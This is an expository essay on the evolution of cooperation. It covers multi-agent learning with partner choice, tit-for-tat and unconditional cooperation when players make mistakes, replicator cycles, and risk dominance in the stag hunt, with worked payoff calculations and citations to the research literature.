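A simpler model shows that cooperators can earn more than the majority without playing more often. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) give each agent a single number, its probability of cooperating. Agents adjust this number by policy gradient, a method that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. Two cooperators receive $b$ each, and two defectors receive $c$ each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector receives $b + c$ and the cooperator receives 0. Defecting therefore always earns an agent $c$ more than cooperating in the current round.

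Consider an episode of two rounds in which partners stay together only if both cooperate. An agent that defects in the first round gets a random new partner in the second. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner cooperated too, and agents that have just cooperated are, on average, more cooperative than the rest. This raises the probability that its second partner cooperates by exactly the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population. Over the two rounds, always-cooperate therefore earns

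$$b\,\mathrm{Var} - 2c$$

more than always-defect. If all agents are equally cooperative, the variance is zero and cooperation cannot pay, because a new partner is no different from the old one. If partners always stay together, or always separate, the bonus disappears and the population converges to defection.

The simulations use $b = 3$ and $c = 0.1$. Suppose 20% of agents always cooperate and 80% always defect, which gives a variance of 0.16. By the formula, a cooperator earns 1.68 per episode on average and a defector earns 1.40. Everyone plays two games, and the rarer strategy earns 20% more. With these payoffs, cooperators earn more than defectors whenever their share is between about 7% and 93%.

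In the averaged version of the model, defectors learn to cooperate more until the two choices earn the same reward. But an agent that cooperates 1% of the time learns over 600 times more slowly than one that cooperates half the time, because it hardly ever tries cooperating. When the researchers add the randomness of individual learning, the long-run population can contain one cluster of pure cooperators and another of pure defectors. Learning stops at both extremes, so a gap in rewards between the clusters can last. Simulations with 1,000 agents produced two such clusters, although the researchers did not report what each earned.

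This obstacle also stalled the Cross learners. The experiment compares cooperators with defectors rather than tit-for-tat players, and the researchers imposed the rule for leaving instead of letting agents learn it. Still, it shows that a cooperative minority can earn more than the defectors even when all agents play the same number of games.

### When most moves are hidden

Leung and colleagues reused the 2020 method of choosing partners, with 30 agents and the original payoffs. In their experiment, an agent knew another agent's last move only if it had played in or watched that game. When agents could rely only on their own games, exploitation became the most common outcome. Adding one random observer to each game raised mutual cooperation above 90% after about 17,000 episodes. Tit-for-tat became the most common strategy, followed by always-cooperate.

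In the early episodes, about 10 different agents picked each always-cooperate agent. By the end, when most of the population cooperated, the number had fallen to about 4. Agents picked an average of 4.26 different partners per episode, so each agent was also picked by an average of 4.26 different agents. If that average also held late in training, always-cooperate agents were by then no more popular than the average agent. These counts ignore repeat choices, but they suggest that cooperators benefit from being popular mainly while they are scarce.

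Retaliation should also do less damage to a reputation here. In the 2020 study, all 19 other agents saw that a tit-for-tat player had just defected. With one observer, only two of the other 29 see it, and one of those two is the defector it retaliated against. If the reputation account is right, the gap between the two strategies should be smaller than in the 2020 study. Leung and colleagues do not report rewards by strategy, so this prediction remains untested.

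Leung and colleagues also raised the exploration rate from 1% to 5%, the same rate as in the 2020 games. Agents learned faster, but more of them learned to always cooperate, and mutual cooperation stayed below 80%. Random moves alone cannot explain this, because two agents that both intend to cooperate would still do so about 95% of the time. The rest of the shortfall must come from how agents respond to each other. Leung and colleagues attribute it to the larger number of always-cooperate agents, which leaves the population less able to resist defectors.

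The payoffs make this plausible. A defector earns 4 against an unconditional cooperator and 1 against a tit-for-tat player that knows its record. If its partners are drawn at random from these two types, it averages more than the 3 from mutual cooperation only when more than two thirds of them are unconditional cooperators. But agents in this experiment choose their partners, and Leung and colleagues observed defectors learning to single out the unconditional cooperators. A defector that does this earns 4 in each game it chooses, even if most of the population would punish it.

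The experiment does not isolate the effect of having more always-cooperate agents, because raising exploration changed both the mix of strategies and the number of accidents. A cleaner test would hold exploration constant and vary the number of always-cooperate agents.

### When new partners are strangers

In *Defection at First Sight*, agents can leave a partner, but new partners have no information about their past. Each agent learns one strategy for a first meeting and another for all later rounds with the same partner. Most learned to defect at the first meeting, and many then stayed anyway, since a new partner would probably defect as well. Others learned to leave a partner that had cooperated, which lets an agent exploit a stranger and leave before the stranger can retaliate.

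In later rounds, most agents played always-cooperate or tit-for-tat. Cooperation levelled off at about 75% after roughly 5 million episodes. It reached only about 60% when agents could also learn a separate strategy for the second round with a partner.

Defecting at the first meeting changes how the two strategies compare. The table shows what a new pair earns over 20 rounds if both defect in the first round, then follow their strategies without mistakes and never leave.

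| Pair | Always-cooperate agent earns | Tit-for-tat agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Two always-cooperate agents | 58 | – |
| One of each | 55 | 60 |
| Two tit-for-tat agents | – | 20 |

Once two tit-for-tat agents defect on each other, they both keep defecting. An always-cooperate agent prevents this by giving up one round's payoff, and its tit-for-tat partner gets 5 from that round. Tit-for-tat therefore earns more when the two are paired, but in an evenly split population with random pairing, always-cooperate averages 56.5 and tit-for-tat averages 40.

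Real agents would show a much smaller difference, because they can leave and their random moves sometimes end a deadlock. Russell and colleagues plot individual rewards from one run without averaging them by strategy. By episode 100, four agents had earned 60, the reward for cooperating in every round. Some of the four played tit-for-tat and stayed with their partners, while others always cooperated but left defectors, so neither strategy had an evident advantage at that point.

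### Who pays for punishment

In the experiments by Dasgupta and Musolesi, punishing another agent reduced the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3. The punisher got back part or all of its loss if the target had defected, to encourage agents to punish defectors rather than cooperators.

With a repayment of 7, an agent that punished a defector lost 3 overall, the same amount as the defector. No population learned to punish, and all ended in defection, even when agents could choose partners by reputation and punishing a defector improved the punisher's reputation. With a repayment of 12, the punisher gained 2 overall and cooperation emerged. In the successful populations, the repayment therefore removed the incentive for second-order free-riding, and agents did not have to learn to punish at a loss.

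In the version that failed, a better reputation could have made up the reward that punishers lost, since an agent plays ten extra rounds each time another agent picks it. But agents choose partners only at the start of an episode, so that gain comes much later than the loss. In the 2020 experiment, retaliation raises an agent's reward at once and lowers it later. In both experiments, the agents learned the response that gave more reward immediately.

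## Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation when players make mistakes

Unconditional cooperators can out-earn a tit-for-tat majority even if nobody chooses partners, as long as players sometimes make mistakes. Suppose every agent plays a very long match against every other agent, and all matches are the same length. The payoffs are the usual 3, 0, 4 and 1, and each move has a 1% chance of being the opposite of what the player intended. A tit-for-tat player responds only to its current partner's previous move, so a player that punishes a defector does not lose standing with anyone else.

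### The payoff table

With these payoffs, a player gets 3 in any round in which its partner cooperates, plus 1 if the player itself defects. If the player cooperates in a fraction $p$ of rounds and its partner in a fraction $q$, the player's average payoff per game is therefore

$$3q + (1-p).$$

To fill in the table, we only need to know how often each player cooperates. An always-cooperate player does so in 99% of rounds and an always-defect player in 1%. A tit-for-tat player facing an always-cooperate player intends to cooperate in 99% of rounds. It succeeds in 99% of those, and it cooperates by accident in 1% of the rounds in which it meant to defect, so it cooperates in 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or 98.02%, of all rounds. The always-cooperate player earns 3 × 0.9802 + 0.01 = 2.95, and the tit-for-tat player earns 3 × 0.99 + 0.0198 = 2.99. Against an always-defect player, a tit-for-tat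 player cooperates in 1.98% of rounds.

Two tit-for-tat players copy each other, so in a long match they cooperate equally often. Their common rate $p$ must satisfy

$$p = 0.99p + 0.01(1-p),$$

and the only solution is $p = 1/2$. Each of them earns 3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.

| Average payoff per game to | Against always-cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 2.98 | 2.95 | 0.04 |
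| Tit-for-tat | 2.99 | 2.00 | 1.01 |
| Always-defect | 3.96 | 1.05 | 1.02 |

The general formulas that Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, derived for matches with mistakes give the same nine numbers.

The 2.00 in the middle is surprising, since two tit-for-tat players who never made mistakes would each earn 3. When one of them defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, while the first goes back to cooperating. The first then retaliates in turn, and the two alternate between earning 4 and 0 until the next accident, which is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or to leave both players defecting. Over a long match, they spend half the rounds alternating, a quarter both cooperating and a quarter both defecting, for an average of 2.

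The rate of mistakes does not change this figure, because if mistakes were ten times rarer, feuds would start ten times less often but last ten times longer.

An always-cooperate agent prevents long runs of retaliation when its partner plays tit-for-tat. If the always-cooperate agent defects by accident, the tit-for-tat player retaliates once, then returns to cooperating because the other agent cooperated anyway. If the tit-for-tat player defects by accident, the always-cooperate agent doesn't retaliate. Against a tit-for-tat player, an always-cooperate agent therefore gets only 0.05 less than the 3 it would get if neither player made mistakes, while a second tit-for-tat player gets a full point less.

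### Twenty agents

Take a population of 14 tit-for-tat, 4 always-cooperate and 2 always-defect agents. Each tit-for-tat agent meets 13 of its own kind, 4 cooperators and 2 defectors, and averages

$$\frac{13 \times 2.00 + 4 \times 2.99 + 2 \times 1.01}{19} = 2.10.$$

An always-cooperate agent earns an average reward of (3 × 2.98 + 14 × 2.95 + 2 × 0.04)/19 = 2.65, and a defector earns (4 × 3.96 + 14 × 1.05 + 1.02)/19 = 1.66. Tit-for-tat agents make up 70% of the population but earn about a fifth less than the always-cooperate minority, which any defector can exploit. All 20 agents play equally often, so the gap doesn't come from some agents playing more games.

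Against a defector, tit-for-tat earns 0.97 more than always-cooperate. Against a tit-for-tat player, it earns 0.95 less, and against an always-cooperate player the two earn almost the same. Tit-for-tat therefore earns more overall only if a player meets at least about as many defectors as tit-for-tat players. Here a player meets 13 tit-for-tat players and 2 defectors, so always-cooperate earns more.

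The next table shows what happens if tit-for-tat agents switch to always-cooperate while the two defectors stay as they are.

| Tit-for-tat agents that have switched | Always-cooperate earns | Tit-for-tat earns | Always-defect earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.65 | 2.10 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 2.65 | 2.16 | 1.81 |
| 7 | 2.66 | 2.47 | 2.73 |
| All 14 | 2.67 | – | 3.81 |

The first tit-for-tat player to switch gains 0.55. In this case the minority's high earnings are a good predictor of the payoff from switching, so the tit-for-tat players are missing an opportunity.

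The cooperators' payoff rises only slightly as others join them, because two always-cooperate agents do a little better together than an always-cooperate agent does with a tit-for-tat player. But the defectors' payoff more than doubles, and once seven agents have switched, defectors earn the most. If all 14 switch, the cooperators get 2.67 each, but any one of them could then raise its payoff to 3.65 by becoming a defector. If every agent eventually defected, each would earn 1.02.

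Always-cooperate therefore earns the highest reward only while enough other agents play tit-for-tat instead. The tit-for-tat majority keeps defectors' rewards low, but its members lose reward by retaliating against each other after mistakes, a loss that unconditional cooperators avoid. The same second-order free-riding appears with partner choice, except that there the punishers lose reward by losing partners.

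### When the lead disappears

Without mistakes, tit-for-tat would earn more than always-cooperate, because the two strategies would behave differently only against defectors, and tit-for-tat does better against them. In the same population of 20, tit-for-tat would average 2.79, always-cooperate 2.68 and always-defect 1.63.

The cooperators' lead also depends on long matches, because a feud takes time to begin. Two tit-for-tat players who start out cooperating can each expect to earn $2 + 0.98^t$ in round $t$, which is 2.98 in the first round, 2.36 in the fiftieth and 2.02 in the two hundredth. Their average over a ten-round match is 2.90. With matches of that length, tit-for-tat players in the population of 20 would earn 2.71, ahead of the cooperators' 2.65. The two strategies earn the same when matches last a little over 20 rounds.

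The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous around 1980 with tournaments in which computer programs played long matches without mistakes. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving programs and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repetitions, and a more elaborate variant, which can break out of alternating defections, won 31%. Knight and colleagues also found that the original mix of entries was especially favourable to tit-for-tat, and that several lesser-known entries performed strongly when players made mistakes.

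### Forgiving some of the time

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with some fixed probability after its partner defects. If that probability is one third, a feud between two generous players soon ends because one of them cooperates after a defection. They cooperate in 97% of rounds and earn 2.94 each, compared with 2.00 for two strict tit-for-tat players. An always-cooperate agent earns 2.96 against a generous player, so its advantage against the majority shrinks from 0.95 to 0.02 when the majority is generous instead of strict.

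If generous players replace the 14 strict ones, the generous players average 2.71, the cooperators 2.66 and the defectors 2.38. The generous majority now earns the most, because its small gain from punishing two defectors is larger than its loss from feuds. A generous player that switched to always-cooperate would earn about 0.06 less. Without any defectors, the cooperators would again earn the most, but only by 0.01.

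Forgiveness also helps defectors, who get 2.02 from a generous player instead of 1.05 from a strict one. Defectors earn more as players forgive more often, which limits how forgiving players can be. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* uses a generous player that forgives 66% of defections, the optimal rate for a game in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 3. That game is the same as the one in the table, but with every payoff lowered by 1. With the table's payoffs, 66% forgiveness and 1% mistakes, a lone defector among generous players would earn 2.97, the same as the generous players. If they forgave more often, the defector would earn more than they would.

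A strategy called win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 4 and changes it after a payoff of 0 or 1. When one of two such players defects by accident, both defect in the next round. Each then receives 1, so both return to cooperation. They earn 2.94 each on average. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (1993) reported in *Nature* that this strategy unexpectedly did better than tit-for-tat in simulated evolution.

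Win-stay, lose-shift also exploits unconditional cooperators. If it defects against one by accident, it earns 4 and keeps defecting until another mistake happens. If 14 win-stay, lose-shift players replaced the tit-for-tat players, this majority would average 2.80 and the always-cooperate agents only 1.59, which makes unconditional cooperation a bad choice. Generous tit-for-tat just removes the cooperators' advantage, because it treats them and its own kind almost equally well.

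### Copying leads in circles

So far, the agents' strategies have been fixed. Suppose now that a large population follows the replicator equation, as it would under payoff-biased copying, and that the only strategies are the three in the table. Write $x_C$, $x_T$ and $x_D$ for the shares of always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and always-defect. Some algebra on the table gives a compact expression for how far tit-for-tat's payoff exceeds the population average:

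$$u_T - \bar{u} = (x_D - x_C)(0.9604\,x_T - 0.0098).$$

The second bracket is positive whenever tit-for-tat has a share above about 1%. Above that share, tit-for-tat spreads when defectors outnumber unconditional cooperators and declines when the reverse is true.

Start with the shares from the example: 70% tit-for-tat, 20% always-cooperate and 10% always-defect. Cooperators outnumber defectors, so tit-for-tat declines. Defectors decline too, since they earn the least, and always-cooperate climbs to about 71%. By then there are few retaliators left, and the remaining defectors multiply at the cooperators' expense until they in turn make up 71%. The tit-for-tat share, which has fallen as low as 16%, now recovers, because tit-for-tat players do well with each other and lose little to defectors. It peaks at 72%, and the population then returns to exactly where it began. The quantity

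$$\frac{x_C\,x_D\,(x_T - 1/98)^{98}}{x_T^{100}}$$

stays constant throughout, which is why the path closes on itself.

Each strategy is thus the clear majority at some point in the circuit. Over a complete circuit, all three earn the same average payoff, 2.00. The ratio between any two strategies' shares returns to its starting value, so under the replicator equation the differences between their payoffs add up to zero. The cooperators' lead of about 0.55 occurs in only one part of the circuit, and defectors or tit-for-tat players could be ahead at other points.

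These circuits are fragile because nothing brings a population back if chance pushes it from one to another. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that the replicator equation with three strategies allows closed paths only in continuous families, one ring inside another. In their own model, players make no mistakes, but tit-for-tat has a slightly reduced payoff because watching one's partner takes effort. Without mutation, defectors take over permanently in this model.

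When Toupo and colleagues added mutation, lasting cycles appeared for some combinations of the mutation rate and the extra cost. Mutation from one strategy to one other was enough, even if it only turned tit-for-tat players into always-cooperate players. In these cycles, the population moves from always-defect to tit-for-tat to always-cooperate and back, and maintains substantial cooperation. After a small disturbance, it returns to the same cycle.

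### How tit-for-tat is lost and regained

In a small population, always-cooperate can replace tit-for-tat even when players make no mistakes. If all the defectors have gone, the two strategies behave identically and earn 3 each, so agents copy one or the other by chance and the shares change at random. Biologists call this neutral drift. With 14 tit-for-tat and 4 always-cooperate agents, always-cooperate has a 4 in 18 chance of taking over the whole population, provided that no other strategy appears in the meantime. The population becomes vulnerable well before then, because a rare defector earns more than the others once always-cooperate agents make up more than two thirds of the population.

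When players make mistakes, a strong payoff advantage replaces this slow drift. A single always-cooperate agent among tit-for-tat players earns 2.95 while they earn about 2, so agents that copy higher earners quickly adopt its strategy.

Returning from defection to cooperation is harder. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns 1.01 while they earn 1.02, because it cooperates in a few rounds after a defector cooperates by accident. Two tit-for-tat players in a population of 20 earn more than the defectors, because the 2.00 they get from each other raises their average to 1.06. In a large population, tit-for-tat earns more than the defectors once about 1% of players use it.

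*Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* shows that when payoffs affect reproduction only weakly and the population is large but finite, selection helps tit-for-tat to replace always-defect if the share it needs to outperform always-defect is below one third. One per cent is far below that, but the help may be slight. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* finds that in a population of 100 with occasional mistakes, a single tit-for-tat player has a 1.3% chance of taking over from defectors, compared with 1% for a player whose strategy made no difference to its payoff. Dozens of tit-for-tat mutants may therefore fail before one succeeds.

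In an earlier study, from 1992, Nowak and Sigmund simulated players who differed in how likely they were to cooperate after each of a partner's two moves. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes the study as showing that tit-for-tat struggles to establish cooperation in a uniform population but can get it started in a mixed one. Once tit-for-tat players had driven out the defectors, more generous players replaced the tit-for-tat players. An article in *Discover* magazine likewise reports that the nice players could not have succeeded without help from less nice ones, who then disappeared.

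### Where a population spends its time

If populations pass through all three strategies, the strategy that is hardest to leave has the largest long-run share. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, modelled this in finite populations. Their model subtracts a small amount from tit-for-tat's payoff, as does the one that Toupo and colleagues later analysed, and each strategy can mutate into either of the others with equal probability. Always-defect is the only strategy that earns strictly more against itself than any alternative earns against it, yet the population can spend practically all its time playing tit-for-tat.

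Two years later, the same researchers replaced the small cost with mistakes, in very long matches, and got the opposite result. With the three strategies in the table, very rare mutations and a large enough population, the long-run share of always-defect approaches 100%. The proof compares the chances that a single mutant will take over. However large the population, an always-cooperate mutant has a good chance of taking over from tit-for-tat players, and so does a defector among unconditional cooperators. But the chance that a tit-for-tat mutant will take over from defectors shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Populations therefore leave tit-for-tat quickly but rarely leave defection.

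The weak-selection formula from Antal and colleagues, applied to the table above, also ranks always-defect first. In pairwise scores, always-cooperate beats tit-for-tat by 0.94, tit-for-tat beats always-defect by 0.94, and always-defect beats always-cooperate by 1.96. Always-defect therefore has the highest total, 1.02, followed by tit-for-tat with 0 and always-cooperate with −1.02, and it stays first at every mutation rate. For ten-round matches without mistakes, the same formula ranked tit-for-tat first. So mistakes and longer matches can give the largest long-run share to the strategy that earns the least against itself.

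If a better strategy is available, the most common strategy can also earn a high reward. Imhof and colleagues calculated long-run shares for a population of 10,000 that could also use win-stay, lose-shift. With the payoff differences used here, win-stay, lose-shift had a share of 100% to four decimal places, with or without generous tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat ended up with a share of almost zero, but it made this outcome easier to reach because it can break up a population of defectors that win-stay, lose-shift could not enter alone.

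When cooperation is less valuable, how often generous players forgive matters more. If cooperating gives the partner only twice what the cooperator gives up, generous players that forgive one defection in ten have a long-run share of 67% in these calculations, and defectors have 30%. If the generous players forgive half of all defections, their share drops to 6% and the defectors' share rises to 89%.

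The outcome also depends on how agents copy one another. In *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover*, players occupy the squares of a grid, play only their neighbours and adopt the strategy of the highest scorer nearby. Without mistakes, defectors spread briefly, and then tit-for-tat takes over most of the grid. The pattern usually stops changing within a few tens of steps, so in this case there is no cycle. Tit-for-tat becomes less common as mistakes become more frequent. In *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, Brembs (1996) had already reviewed such models and concluded that changing any of the game's many parameters will change the outcome.

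### Why no strategy is safe for good

*No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) shows that no strategy without randomness, however clever, can end the cycles in games without mistakes where the future matters enough. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, selection removes any small group of players doing something else. Strategies without randomness are not stable in this sense because two of them can behave identically in the current population and differently towards a newcomer.

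Suppose a population consists of tit-for-tat players and a few patient players, who retaliate only after two defections in a row. As long as everyone cooperates, the two types behave identically. Now suppose a newcomer defects in the first round and plays tit-for-tat afterwards. The newcomer and a tit-for-tat player take turns defecting forever, and each averages 2 per round. A patient player ignores the first defection, so it and the newcomer cooperate from then on and each earn 3 per round. The newcomer therefore gives the patient players an advantage over the tit-for-tat players.

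García and van Veelen call this kind of two-step takeover an indirect invasion. A harmless variant drifts in, and its presence lets in a strategy that could not have entered otherwise. The simplest example is the path from tit-for-tat through always-cooperate to always-defect. If any strategy can appear, every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game can be invaded this way, including defection, so cooperation can always return. In García and van Veelen's simulations, populations kept moving between equilibria with different levels of cooperation, as predicted.

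Short simulations can end before recurring cycles become visible. In an early study by Axelrod with populations of 20, strategies resembling tit-for-tat prevailed, although cooperation sometimes collapsed within the 50 to 150 generations simulated. Kristian Lindgren later ran simulations that included mistakes for up to 90,000 generations and found recurring cycles.

Mistakes weaken the theoretical result somewhat. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* proves that if players always have some chance of erring, a strategy can be evolutionarily stable provided that it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Mistakes make every sequence happen occasionally, so a variant that would respond differently to one of them eventually does. Always-defect passes this test, but tit-for-tat fails because a player caught in a cycle of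 retaliation would do better to forgive. This kind of stability protects a strategy only against small groups of newcomers. In a finite population, chance can produce a group large enough to succeed, such as two tit-for-tat players among 18 defectors.

How long such an accident takes depends on how new strategies arise. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) compared two kinds of mutation among the eight strategies that consist of a first move, a fixed response to cooperation and a fixed response to defection. When any strategy could mutate into any other, tit-for-tat was the most common over a wide range of conditions, and always-defect overtook it only when payoffs affected reproduction very strongly. When a mutation could change only one of the three components, always-defect overtook tit-for-tat even when payoffs had a much weaker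 effect on reproduction.

The number of changes needed to turn one strategy into another helps to explain the difference. A tit-for-tat player becomes an unconditional cooperator by changing one response. A defector has to change both its first move and its response to cooperation to become a tit-for-tat player. Agents that explore by varying one response at a time, as Q-learners do, are closer to this second case.

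The choice of strategies to include also affects the result. García and Traulsen note that two of the three usual strategies, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat, cooperate fully with copies of themselves. The population would therefore spend two thirds of its time in cooperative states even if payoffs had no effect. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, published in 2025, starts from the same three strategies and argues for unbiased sets whose members are equally hard to compute.

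García and van Veelen conclude that how agents explore probably affects the level of cooperation more than how sophisticated their strategies are. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) supports the emphasis on exploration, finding that more of it can help cooperation that rests on repeated dealings between the same partners (direct reciprocity). One possible reason, based on the table, is that a defecting population of 20 needs two tit-for-tat players at the same time to escape, which frequent exploration makes more likely.

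## A coordination game in which the lower-paying convention prevails

In a coordination game, the whole population can miss out on the higher reward, unlike in cases where a minority earns more than the majority. Every agent earns the most it can given what the others do, but all of them would earn more if they had settled on a different strategy together. This gap can last indefinitely because no agent gains by switching alone.

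The usual example is the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare without knowing the other's choice. A hunter who chooses stag gets a reward of 4 if the partner does too and 0 otherwise. A hunter who chooses hare always gets 3. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither hunter is tempted to betray a cooperative partner, because the best reply to a stag hunter is to hunt stag.

Everyone hunting hare is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone hunting stag. Each agent gets 4 if all hunt stag and 3 if all hunt hare, but an agent that switches from hare to stag alone gets 0. If a fraction $x$ of a large population hunts stag, a stag hunter gets $4x$ on average, which is more than 3 only if $x$ is above 75%.

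### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The game has two strategies, A and B. An A player gets $a$ against another A player and $b$ against a B player. A B player gets $c$ against an A player and $d$ against another B player. In a coordination game, each strategy is the best reply to itself, so $a > c$ and $d > b$.

A is payoff-dominant if $a > d$, which means that everyone earns more when all play A than when all play B. A is risk-dominant if $a + b > c + d$, which means that A earns more on average against a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy. Stag is payoff-dominant because 4 is more than 3. But hare is risk-dominant because it averages 3 against such a partner, while stag averages 2.

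Under the replicator equation, a population that starts with more than 75% stag hunters ends up with only stag hunters, and one that starts with fewer ends up with only hare hunters. Either population then stays that way. With exploration, a population can cross the 75% line in either direction, so we can ask where it spends most of its time.

### Counting the mutations

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) adds continual random mutations to a finite population in which the more successful strategy otherwise spreads. When mutations are very rare, a large population spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant convention, even if the other convention gives everyone a higher payoff.

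Hare prevails because it is harder to leave than stag. In a population of 20, each agent plays against all the others. In every round, each agent adopts the strategy that currently pays better, except that with a 1% chance it does the opposite. If everyone hunts stag and five agents switch to hare in the same round, each remaining stag hunter has only 14 stag-hunting partners out of 19. It earns 2.95, less than the 3 that hare pays, so the population moves to hare. For the population to return to stag, 16 agents would have to switch in the same round.

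Five or more simultaneous mutations happen about once in 730,000 rounds, while the sixteen needed to leave hare happen about once in $2 \times 10^{28}$ rounds. If mutations are rarer, both waits get longer, but the wait to leave hare grows much faster.

### A condition for which strategy is more common

The agents in this example follow payoffs exactly unless they mutate. Real learners are noisier, and so is the payoff-biased copying that Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008) studied in *Strategy abundance in 2 × 2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*. An agent picks another at random and copies it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is how much more the other agent earns and $\beta$ is the strength of selection. Agents sometimes copy others who earn less, so a single mutant can take over the population by chance.

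In a population of $N$ agents, A has a higher average share than B exactly when

$$a(N-2) + bN > cN + d(N-2).$$

This holds for any mutation rate and any strength of selection. The formula means that A is more common in the long run if A earns more when the population is evenly split. With $N/2$ agents of each type, an A player meets $N/2 - 1$ others of its own type and $N/2$ of the other type, and doubling these numbers gives the coefficients on the left-hand side. In a large population, the condition becomes ordinary risk dominance.

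The proof uses symmetry. If the two sides are equal, A's lead over B when there are $j$ A players equals B's lead over A when there are $j$ B players. The population is then just as likely to contain $j$ A players as $j$ B players, so the average shares are equal. Raising $a$ or $b$ from that point can only raise A's average share.

In a stag hunt with 20 agents, stag scores 4 × 18 + 0 × 20 = 72 and hare scores 3 × 20 + 3 × 18 = 114, so hare is more common. The condition does not give the size of hare's majority, which depends on selection and mutation.

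If mutations are rare, what matters is again how often a single mutant of each type takes over. Suppose that $j$ agents currently hunt stag. Hare hunters then earn $3 - 4(j-1)/19$ more than stag hunters. The number of stag hunters is more likely to fall than to rise by a factor of $e$ raised to $\beta$ times this lead. Multiplying these factors over all 19 mixed states gives the ratio of the two takeover probabilities, and multiplying the factors means adding the leads in the exponent. Hare leads in the first 15 states by a total of 22.9, and stag leads in the last four by a total of 1.9. The difference is 21, so

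$$\frac{\text{chance that one hare hunter takes over}}{\text{chance that one stag hunter takes over}} = e^{21\beta}.$$

With a selection strength of 0.1, the ratio is $e^{2.1}$, or about 8.2. A lone hare hunter takes over from stag hunters 6.5% of the time, and a lone stag hunter takes over from hare hunters 0.8% of the time. If payoffs had no effect, both figures would be 5%. The population therefore spends 8.2/9.2, or about 89%, of its time hunting hare, and its long-run average payoff is 3.11 instead of the 4 it would earn if everyone always hunted stag.

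Selection this weak hardly affects any single decision. An agent copies someone who earns 1 more than it does with probability 52%, and someone who earns 1 less with probability 48%. These small biases add up because a mutant has to pass through every mixed state in turn, and larger populations have more of these states. For this game, the ratio is $e^{\beta(N+1)}$, which is about 24,000 for 100 agents.

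### Where the condition holds

The result from Antal and colleagues requires a well-mixed population in which agents of each type are equally likely to mutate into the other. An agent's payoff must be the sum of separate payoffs from each partner. The strategies may differ only in their payoffs, so that copying depends only on the difference between them.

Some familiar models do not meet the last requirement. In the standard Moran process, agents reproduce in proportion to their fitness, so the ratio of two fitnesses matters rather than the difference. The condition therefore holds only when selection is weak.

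Hunts by larger groups do not meet the requirement that payoffs add up. Gokhale and Traulsen (2011), in *Strategy abundance in evolutionary many-player games with multiple strategies*, worked out the long-run shares of strategies in such games under weak selection. Suppose that agents hunt in threes and that any two stag hunters can bring down the stag, for 4 each. A stag hunter succeeds unless both partners hunt hare, so hunting stag earns more when over half of the population does it. For two strategies in groups of three and rare mutations, the more common strategy is the one with the higher total when its payoffs with two, one and no stag-hunting partners are added up. Stag's total is 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 and hare's is 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so hare is still more common. Stag has the better payoff in half of the possible mixtures, but its lead there is never more than 1, while hare's lead in the other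 half reaches 3.

### How long the long run is

An average over a very long time may be a poor description of any period short enough to observe. Antal and colleagues point out that in coordination games with strong selection, mutants of both types almost always fail, so the population can stay at one convention for a very long time.

In the population of 20, raising the selection strength from 0.1 to 1 leaves a lone stag hunter with about one chance in 48 billion of taking over from hare hunters. A lone hare hunter still has a 2.8% chance of taking over from stag hunters, so a population that starts with stag would switch to hare fairly soon. With 200 agents, the hare hunter's chance also falls below one in a hundred billion. The theory still predicts that such a population will hunt hare nearly all the time in the long run, but in practice it will keep hunting whichever animal it starts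 with.

For large populations that follow payoffs closely, I think history is a better guide to the prevailing convention than risk dominance. Risk dominance matters more when populations are small or copying is noisy. It also matters before any convention exists, because a random starting mixture is more likely to have less than the 75% share of stag hunters above which stag pays more.

### When exploration leads in one direction

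So far, agents have explored equally often under both conventions. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, objected that the lower-paying convention prevails mostly because of this assumption. If mutations represent experiments, agents who already earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to experiment, while agents at the worse convention might experiment to find something better.

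In the example, strategy 1 pays 8 against itself and 0 against strategy 2, while strategy 2 pays 4 against strategy 1 and 6 against itself. Strategy 1 pays more only when over 60% of agents use it. The population therefore leaves the better convention, where everyone uses strategy 1, if 40% of agents mutate, but leaves the worse one, where everyone uses strategy 2, only if 60% do. Let the mutation rate be $\varepsilon$ near the worse convention and $\varepsilon^{\alpha}$ near the better one. In a large population, the better convention prevails if $\alpha$ is greater than 60/40, or 1.5.

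The same calculation for the stag hunt gives 75/25, or 3. If hare hunters experimented 10% of the time, stag hunters would have to experiment less than 0.1% of the time for stag to prevail. That gap is large, but not absurd for agents that explore less once they are doing well. Bergin and Lipman proved more generally that any long-run outcome of the process without mutations can become the predicted outcome once mutations are added, if their rates are chosen suitably. They concluded that a theory of long-run behaviour needs a model of why mutations happen.

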